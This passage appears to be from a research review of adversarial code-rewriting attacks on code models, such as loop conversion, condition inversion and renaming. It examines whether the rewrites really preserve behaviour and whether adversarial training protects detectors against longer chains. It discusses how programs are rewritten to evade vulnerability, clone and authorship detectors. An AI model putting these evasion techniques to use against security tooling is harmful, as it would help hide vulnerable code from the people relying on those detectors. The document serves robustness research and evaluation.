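The rule for loop conversion that Zhang and colleagues published turns `for (S1; E; S2) S3` into `S1; while (E) { S3; S2 }`, with no side condition. It works for the original `countAbove`, but not for the version with `continue` mentioned earlier:

```java
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] <= t) continue;
        count++;
    }
```

The rule produces:

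```java
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] <= t) continue;
        count++;
        i++;
    }
```

For the array {5, 1, 7} and a threshold of 3, the for-loop counts 5, skips 1, counts 7 and gives 2. In the while-loop, `continue` jumps back to the loop condition without reaching `i++`, so `i` stays at 1 and the program never stops. Both versions give 3 for {5, 6, 7}, so a test with no elements to skip would miss the fault.

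The simplest repair is to convert a loop only if its body has no `continue` that belongs to that loop. An unlabelled `continue` in a nested loop is harmless because it restarts only the nested loop. Alternatively, the tool can copy the increment in front of each `continue`:

```java
        if (a[i] <= t) { i++; continue; }
```

In Java, the rewrite also needs to put braces around the loop and the `int i` declaration moved out of its header. Otherwise, a later `for (int i = 0; ...)` in the same block will not compile.

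Mahmud and colleagues' conversion for Python avoids the problem with `continue` because it fetches the next element at the top of the loop body. A Python loop can also have an `else` block that runs only if no `break` ended the loop, so the tool uses an extra variable to track whether one did. The tool leaves the loop unconverted if the surrounding code has redefined `iter` or `next`, the built-in functions that the converted loop would call.

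Two more of Zhang and colleagues' rules miss some cases as published, although their code may be stricter. The do-while rule puts a copy of the loop body before a while-loop, so a `break` in the copy is no longer inside the loop it should exit. The rule that turns a switch statement into a series of if-statements doesn't account for *fall-through*, where execution in C continues into the next case unless it reaches a `break`.

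### Reordering and inverting conditions

Two neighbouring statements can be swapped only if neither sets a variable that the other reads or sets. This rules out swapping `x = 1; y = x;`, `y = x; x = 1;` or `x = 1; x = 2;`. In C, comparing names is not enough, because `*p = 1;` and `y = *q;` share no names but depend on each other if `p` and `q` point to the same memory.

Side effects add a further condition. Suppose a method prints "start" and then runs `int n = a.length;`. If `a` is null, the method prints the message and then fails. With the two statements swapped, it fails without printing anything. Moving a statement that can fail is safe only if no one can tell afterwards whether the other statement ran. Swapping `count` and `n` in `countAbove` meets this condition because `count` disappears when the method fails.

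In Strike, Duan and colleagues keep two statements in order when one visibly uses a variable that the other sets. This check could still allow two calls such as `openLog();` and `writeHeader();` to be swapped, even though their order matters.

To invert a condition, the tool must match each else-branch to the right `if`. In `if (x) if (y) A; else B;`, the else-branch belongs to the inner `if`. The tool must also negate the whole condition, so `a || b` becomes `!(a || b)`, not `!a || b`. Mahmud and colleagues add parentheses before negating, and do not invert an `if` whose else-branch is another `if`.

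Floating-point numbers are a subtler trap. They include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which can result from dividing zero by zero. The comparisons `>`, `<`, `>=` and `<=` are all false when either side is NaN. Suppose that `countAbove` worked on such numbers and one element was NaN:

| Code | Is NaN counted? |
|---|---|
| `if (a[i] > t) count++;` | No |
| `if (!(a[i] > t)) {} else count++;` | No |
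| `if (a[i] <= t) {} else count++;` | Yes |

Putting "not" in front of a comparison is safe, but replacing `>` with `<=` requires knowing that neither side can be NaN, for example because both are integers.

### Published rewrites that change behaviour by design

Some published rewrites break the definition even when they work as intended. Ramakrishnan and colleagues require a rewritten program to behave like the original, but the print statements they insert change its output. In their opening example, code2seq correctly names a method `indexOfTarget`, but predicts `search` after they add logging statements. This is still a reasonable test of method naming, since logging doesn't change what the method is for. But the same insertion could make a programming contest solution wrong, because the judge compares the output.

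Zhang and colleagues do the reverse and delete print statements. They describe these statements as debugging hints, but their formal rule covers any `printf` call with constant arguments. Their dataset consists of solutions to programming problems, where `printf("YES")` may well be the program's answer.

Adding print statements or function arguments is fairly common in rewrites that are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collected 28 publications that use such rewrites, of which five add print statements and five add arguments to functions. A new required argument breaks every call that the tool doesn't update, and those calls are often outside the code the tool can access.

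Quiring and colleagues replace a C++ `string`, which grows as needed, with an array declared as `char s[1000]`, and acknowledge that the two are "not strictly equivalent". In C++ as of 2019, reading in a word too long for the array would write past its end. This overflow doesn't change who wrote the program, so the rewrite is tolerable in an attack on authorship attribution. In an attack on a vulnerability detector, the rewrite would add a vulnerability and could make the original label wrong.

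### How errors compound

If each rewrite preserves behaviour with probability $p$, and errors are independent, a chain of $k$ rewrites preserves it with probability $p^k$.

| Each rewrite correct | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.5% |

An error rate of 1% per rewrite is tolerable for chains of five steps but not for chains of 50. Rewriting a whole codebase requires an even lower rate. Mahmud and colleagues note that one variant of a repository changes thousands of sites, so even a rare fault is likely to show up. A rule that fails at one site in 10,000 would break about 26% of variants with 3,000 changed sites.

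Independence often fails, and $p^k$ can then be too low or too high. It is too low when errors cluster. Suppose a loop conversion fails on every loop in the 5% of programs that use `continue` everywhere, and never fails on the others. Five conversions then leave 95% of programs intact, while $p^k$ gives 77%.

The estimate is too high when one rewrite creates the conditions under which another fails. For example, the ordinary code used to measure $p$ may contain few loops with `continue`, but an earlier rewrite in the chain may have inserted one. Such failures can't happen if each rewrite is correct on every program it accepts, because each program in the chain is then equivalent to the one before it, and so to the original.

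The search can also favour faulty programs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are faulty, and that faulty candidates change the model's answer 40% of the time and correct ones 10% of the time. The attack then produces 115 successes, of which 20 (17%) are faulty, compared with 5% of all candidates.

When a chain breaks a program, a binary search over the intermediate programs can find the faulty step. This takes about five rounds of testing for a chain of 32 rewrites, provided that the tests catch the fault and no later rewrite hides it. *SCRBench* (2026) tests whether language models can identify which rewrite in a sequence changed a program's behaviour.

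### Running the programs

The most direct check is to run both versions on the same inputs. Quiring and colleagues did this with the test file for each contest problem and found that the output never changed. This tests the whole chain at once, including interactions between rewrites. But it tests only the inputs in the file, so the fixed-size array passes as long as every word in the file fits in it. They also mention that some of the library functions they swap behave differently when memory runs out, which a contest test is unlikely to trigger.

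Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 rewrites on a much larger scale. They applied each one separately at every possible site in three Python projects, SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray, and ran about 43,000 tests. No test's outcome changed. Testing the rewrites separately makes faults easy to trace but can miss interactions between rewrites, so they also ran each variant that combined rewrites against the tests for its bug. Neither check covers code that the tests don't reach.

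Many datasets contain isolated functions that can't run. Duan and colleagues ran programs only for vulnerability detection, where they put each rewritten function back into its full source file from the Juliet suite. A vulnerable program had to show the same category of failure as before, and a benign one had to finish normally with the same output. They got a reliable verdict for about 88% of the eligible cases.

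| Victim model | Cases checked | Verdict preserved | Success before check | Confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 88.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| CodeGPT | 88.2% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| CodeT5 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

Changed behaviour therefore explains very little of Strike's success on the checked cases. The missing 12% may be harder, but even if every attack on them had failed, the confirmed rate for CodeBERT would be about 86%. A bigger limitation is that a vulnerable program can keep the same type of failure while the rest of its behaviour changes.

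The check also makes it even less clear whether these programs come from Juliet or Devign, since Devign's functions have no Juliet source files to be put back into. The paper may therefore describe either the dataset or the check incorrectly.

### Checking without running

For all three tasks, Duan and colleagues also used rules to compare the original and rewritten code. A rewritten program counts as a successful attack only if it passes every check that applies.

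| Rewrite | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control-structure replacement | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Control structures are the hardest to verify, probably because a loop conversion can go wrong in many ways. If these rates applied independently, about 89% of chains with one rewrite of each type would pass all four checks.

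A rewritten program can pass the checks and still behave differently from the original. The rules for dead code require that the original statements stay unchanged and that the new ones don't assign to existing variables, call functions or redirect control. Inserting `int first = a[0];` into `countAbove` satisfies these rules. But for an empty array, the original returns 0 and the new version fails, because there is no first element to read.

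Compilation is an even weaker check. Rath and colleagues confirmed that every file they rewrote from the Devign dataset compiles, but the while-loop that never stops also compiles. Two of them also compared 100 rewritten files with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour, though they were judging their own tool. Even if the sample was random, finding no errors in 100 files is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The files were spread over all their types of rewrite, so the evidence for any one type is weaker.

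*Fool Me If You Can* (2026), which tests models that compare compiled programs, also reports only partial validation for some of its rewrites and no formal proof.

### What human studies measure

Quiring and colleagues gave nine files to each of 15 participants: four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professionals. Three files were unmodified examples. The participants knew that three of the other six had been modified and had to identify them. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The professionals also scored 60%, and the undergraduates did best with 67%.

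The researchers conclude that the modifications are hard to spot. This is plausible, but the study is small. The spread between participants implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 72%, which is consistent with either guessing or a moderate ability to spot changes.

In Duan and colleagues' study, 12 experienced programmers rated 330 pairs of original and rewritten code for naturalness and similarity. Strike scored well on both. These ratings matter to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but the programmers were not asked whether the programs still did the same thing, and a misplaced `i++` can change what a program does while still looking natural.

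### An audit of published tools

Hort and colleagues checked other researchers' rewrites. They took 39 from four published tools for C and C++, including Quiring and colleagues', and applied them to functions from Devign. They inspected up to 20 results of each rewrite by hand and rejected the rewrite if they found any change in behaviour. They rejected 23 of the 39.

One fault came from moving a counter's declaration into a loop header. A second loop used the same variable, which was no longer in scope. The rewrite lacked the side condition that nothing outside the first loop uses the variable.

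The result is alarming, but it counts a rewrite that fails once in 20 uses the same as one that always fails, so it doesn't mean that 59% of rewritten programs are wrong. The researchers also used the tools on unfamiliar material, since Devign consists of isolated functions, some of which contain assembly code. This may explain why the audit found so many faults when Quiring and colleagues found no changed output on complete contest programs. A rewrite that was safe on one dataset therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

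The audit also does not establish that the other 16 rewrites are safe. Twenty clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, and at that rate fewer than half of chains of five rewrites would be correct. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) more usefully reports the share of faulty programs for each type of rewrite, and describes these shares as low. Other researchers could use such figures to estimate $p$ for their own chains.

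Models can also change their answers when the rewrites appear to be correct. The 16 rewrites that passed the audit changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. But both detectors were right on less than 65% of the original functions. Only four of the rewrites applied to every function, and these changed spacing, comments or dead code. Most of the others rarely applied, some to three of the 2,732 test functions, so the audit left few well-tested rewrites that change a program's existing structure.

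## Does training on short chains protect against longer ones?

If rewriting a program can change a model's answer, an obvious remedy is to train the model on rewritten programs. *Adversarial training* goes further and trains on the version of each program that the current model handles worst. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)\Bigr].$$

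The inner maximum is the k-adversary's problem. The outer minimum is over the model weights $w$, chosen to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training programs. Training has to alternate between the two because the most damaging chain can change whenever the weights do.

### Why long chains don't fit in the training loop

With eight possible rewrites, chains of length five and a training set of 150,000 methods, one full search would cover about 4.9 billion rewritten programs. At the speed of the researchers' attack on code2seq, that would take almost nine years, and training needs many such searches. A search limited to single rewrites would take about 19 hours.

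Another obstacle is that the rewrites operate on syntax trees, while the models take word pieces or sampled tree paths as input. Each search would therefore have to call an external program-analysis tool and convert its output.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid most of this work by training only on single rewrites and preparing the sketches in advance. A sketch with unfilled holes doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the tool produces it once and changes only the names in the holes during training.

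They simplify the search in two more ways. They choose new names only once per pass through the training data for seq2seq, and once every two passes for code2seq. They also pick the rewrite that is worst for a whole batch of programs, even if another would be worse for a particular program. The final loss gives 40% of the weight to the original programs and 60% to the rewritten ones.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) reduce the number of places in a program that can affect the prediction, which leaves an attacker fewer useful sites. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, this requires solving a computationally demanding optimisation problem and training several models.

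### Trained on one rewrite, attacked with five

The table compares normal training with training on single rewrites. The attack samples ten chains of length five and uses gradients to choose names, as before.

| Model and dataset | Normal, clean F1 | Normal, attacked | Trained on k=1, clean F1 | Trained on k=1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, java-small | 37.8 | 11.5 | 40.7 | 26.3 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 | 9.8 | 37.8 | 29.7 |
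| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 | 10.4 | 36.2 | 29.4 |
| seq2seq, Py150 | 34.3 | 16.5 | 41.8 | 33.4 |
| code2seq, java-small | 41.4 | 15.5 | 43.6 | 27.3 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 | 12.1 | 40.6 | 22.0 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 20.6 |
| code2seq, Py150 | 39.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 25.1 |

On CodeSearchNet Java, the normally trained seq2seq model kept 30% of its score under attack, and the model trained on single rewrites kept 79%. This is a demanding test because the attack selected the names and the worst chain separately for each model.

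Training on single rewrites also reduced the extra harm from longer chains. When chains grew from one rewrite to five, the normally trained seq2seq models lost another 7.6 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for the models trained on single rewrites. For code2seq, the training reduced the extra loss from 6.9 points to about 4.4. So training on short chains helps against longer ones, at least when the chains contain the same eight rewrites. The researchers didn't train a model on chains of five, so it isn't clear how much more protection that would give.

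Adversarial training can also appear to work because it makes the model's gradients less useful to the attacker. The results rule out the crudest form of this problem, since names chosen using gradients still did more harm than random names in all eight rows.

The average gain under the five-rewrite attack was 17.6 points for seq2seq but only about 8.4 for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq is harder to protect because one rewrite can change several of its tree paths at once. In `countAbove`, for example, renaming `count` changes every path that ends at one of its three occurrences.

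They didn't test this conjecture, and there are other possible explanations. One is that the names used to train code2seq were up to two passes old. Training on rewrites also raised seq2seq's clean score by 5.8 points on average and code2seq's by 1.0, so about half of the difference in gains could come from seq2seq improving in general.

The choice of training examples mattered too. The table shows the average gain over normal training under the same attack.

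| Training method | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Add one randomly rewritten copy of each program | +6.1 | −0.4 |
| Choose the worst rewrite, with random names | +13.0 | +4.6 |
| Choose the worst rewrite, with names chosen by gradient | +17.6 | +8.4 |

The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes a similar result from a comparison of adversarial training methods, where examples that fooled the model improved robustness more than examples that were merely altered.

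### Random chains of one and five

Vahdat Pour and colleagues doubled each training set by adding copies with one random rewrite, copies with five, or copies from their guided search, and then retrained the models. The table shows how much retraining raised scores on rewritten test programs, as a percentage of the original model's score, averaged over the five tasks.

| Added training programs | Tested on one rewrite | Tested on five | Tested on guided search | Mean |
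|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rewrite | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.11% |
| Five random rewrites | 4.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.39% |
| Guided search | 19.5% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 23.05% |

In Vahdat Pour and colleagues' experiments, when the test programs had five rewrites, training on single rewrites gave less than a third of the benefit of training on five. Chains of five were better training data even for tests with one rewrite. These findings are compatible with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' result, because Ramakrishnan's method keeps choosing damaging rewrites as the model changes, whereas Vahdat Pour and colleagues fixed one random version of each program in advance. The findings do suggest that randomly chosen short chains aren't enough to protect against longer ones.

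The large gains from guided search are suspicious because the rewritten programs may contain clues to the answer. After that retraining, code2vec scored 53.1 on the guided test programs but only 36.1 on the unmodified ones, while a robust model should score about the same on both. In the paper's example, a rewrite adds an argument called `currentJoinPoint` to a method originally named `currentJoinPoint`. A model could learn to copy such arguments, which would explain at least part of the gain in method naming.

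Retraining also lowered scores on unmodified programs, by 7.6% on average with guided search and by 12.3% with single random rewrites. The loss for code2seq on summarisation was 30.5% even with guided search.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues retrained three clone detectors on the original programs and a mix of new variants from CloneGen's four search strategies. The table shows the share of rewritten clones that each detector missed.

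| Detector | Learned search, before | Learned search, after | Genetic search, before | Genetic search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM | 44.2% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| ASTNN | 40.1% | 13.2% | 35.9% | 12.0% |
| TBCCD | 12.9% | 15.8% | 32.9% | 2.9% |

The paper presents the 13.2% and 15.8% as the shares of clones that can still escape detection after retraining. TBCCD's share rose, however, even though the training mixture included programs from the learned search. Its overall F1 on these programs improved slightly, from 0.863 to 0.872, because it raised fewer false alarms.

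Even the improvements may be overstated. The training and test variants came from the same source programs, so seeing other versions of the test programs during training may have helped the detectors.

To keep training and test programs separate, Duan and colleagues split each test set in half. They used one half to generate extra training examples and attacked the other half to build fixed test sets. In clone detection, models trained on renamings from ITGen and BeamAttack classified 77.7% and 75.1% of Strike's programs correctly, averaged over three victim models. In the reverse test, CodeGPT and CodeT5 trained on Strike's examples classified 89% to 96% of the programs from the three renaming attacks correctly.

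Training on structural rewrites and renaming together therefore seems to carry over better than training on renaming alone. This is partly expected because Strike also renames. Training on Strike without its renaming stage would show whether structural rewrites alone protect against renaming.

In vulnerability detection, models trained on ALERT's renamings classified 50.8% of Strike's programs correctly, compared with 68.6% for models trained on Strike's own examples. The choice of training examples mattered less for summarisation. On Strike's programs, CodeGPT reached a BLEU-4 score of 9.9 after training on Strike's examples and 9.5 after training on ALERT's, compared with about 20 on unmodified code.

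These test sets contain only programs that fooled the original model, so it scores zero on them. Any change to the weights is likely to correct some of those errors, and a vulnerability detector that guessed at random would get half of them right. A fair baseline would be a model retrained without any rewritten programs.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) includes ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. On average, the original models lost 78.2% of their score on altered inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this loss to 12.8%, and fine-tuning on altered inputs reduced it to 8.2%. Without the baseline, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from training on altered inputs.

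### Rewrites that were not in the training data

The studies above mostly test models on kinds of rewrite they have already seen. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether the gains carry over to other rewrites. They applied 11 rewrites to two datasets and retrained six detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on one rewrite at a time. The table shows the average change from the score on unmodified programs, in percentage points.

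| Training programs | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same rewrite as in the test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different rewrite | −3.2 | −5.9 |

By the researchers' calculation, training on the tested rewrite restored 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different rewrite made the drop larger, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. The 77.5% figure exaggerates the change, apparently because it averages percentages across models, some of which had lost very little before. The average drop on VulDeePecker grew by 1.6 points, or about 37%.

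Training on a random mixture that left out the tested rewrite worked better and recovered part of the lost performance. Risse and Böhme expected this because some of their rewrites resemble each other, such as those that add different kinds of comment. Their set is also a limited test of structural rewriting, since it includes moving a function's body into a new function and adding code that never runs, but not converting loops or inverting conditions.

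These results narrow the conclusion from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. Their models had trained on all eight rewrites that appeared in the longer chains, so only the combinations were new. Training a model on seven of the rewrites and then attacking it with chains that include the eighth would show whether the protection extends to a rewrite absent from training.

Risse and Böhme also tested whether detectors change their answer when an edit removes the vulnerability. They paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions. After standard training, the six detectors classified only 43.4% of these functions correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. Adversarial training rewards a model for keeping the same answer after an edit, so it could make this problem worse. Studies of retraining should therefore test patched programs too.

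### Old attacks and new searches

A retrained model can pass a test on stored attacks and still be easy to fool. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible chains fool a model on some program, and retraining fixes 45 of them. If the test set contains one of the original 50, the retrained model has a 90% chance of getting it right. But an attacker who tries the chains in random order will still find one of the remaining five, after about 167 attempts on average, compared with 20 before retraining.

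Most of the studies above test retrained models on stored attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not run their learned search against the retrained detectors, and Duan and colleagues say their results apply to fixed test sets. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* reports that retraining improved accuracy on earlier ALERT examples by 87.6% for CodeBERT and 93.3% for GraphCodeBERT, but these figures don't show how the models would fare against a new ALERT search. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) still uses two static attacks to measure the effect of retraining.

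Failing a stored test is more informative than passing one, because a model that still makes the old errors isn't robust. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) found that stored examples from two attacks, CARROT and its own GraphCodeAttack, remained hard to defend against in authorship attribution and vulnerability prediction.

*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) ran new searches against the models that ALERT's creators had retrained, using two renaming attacks. It found much lower attack success rates for CodeBERT models retrained on examples from its own attack, RNNS, than for ALERT's retrained models. Duan and colleagues could run the same kind of test for structural rewrites by attacking their retrained models with Strike again.
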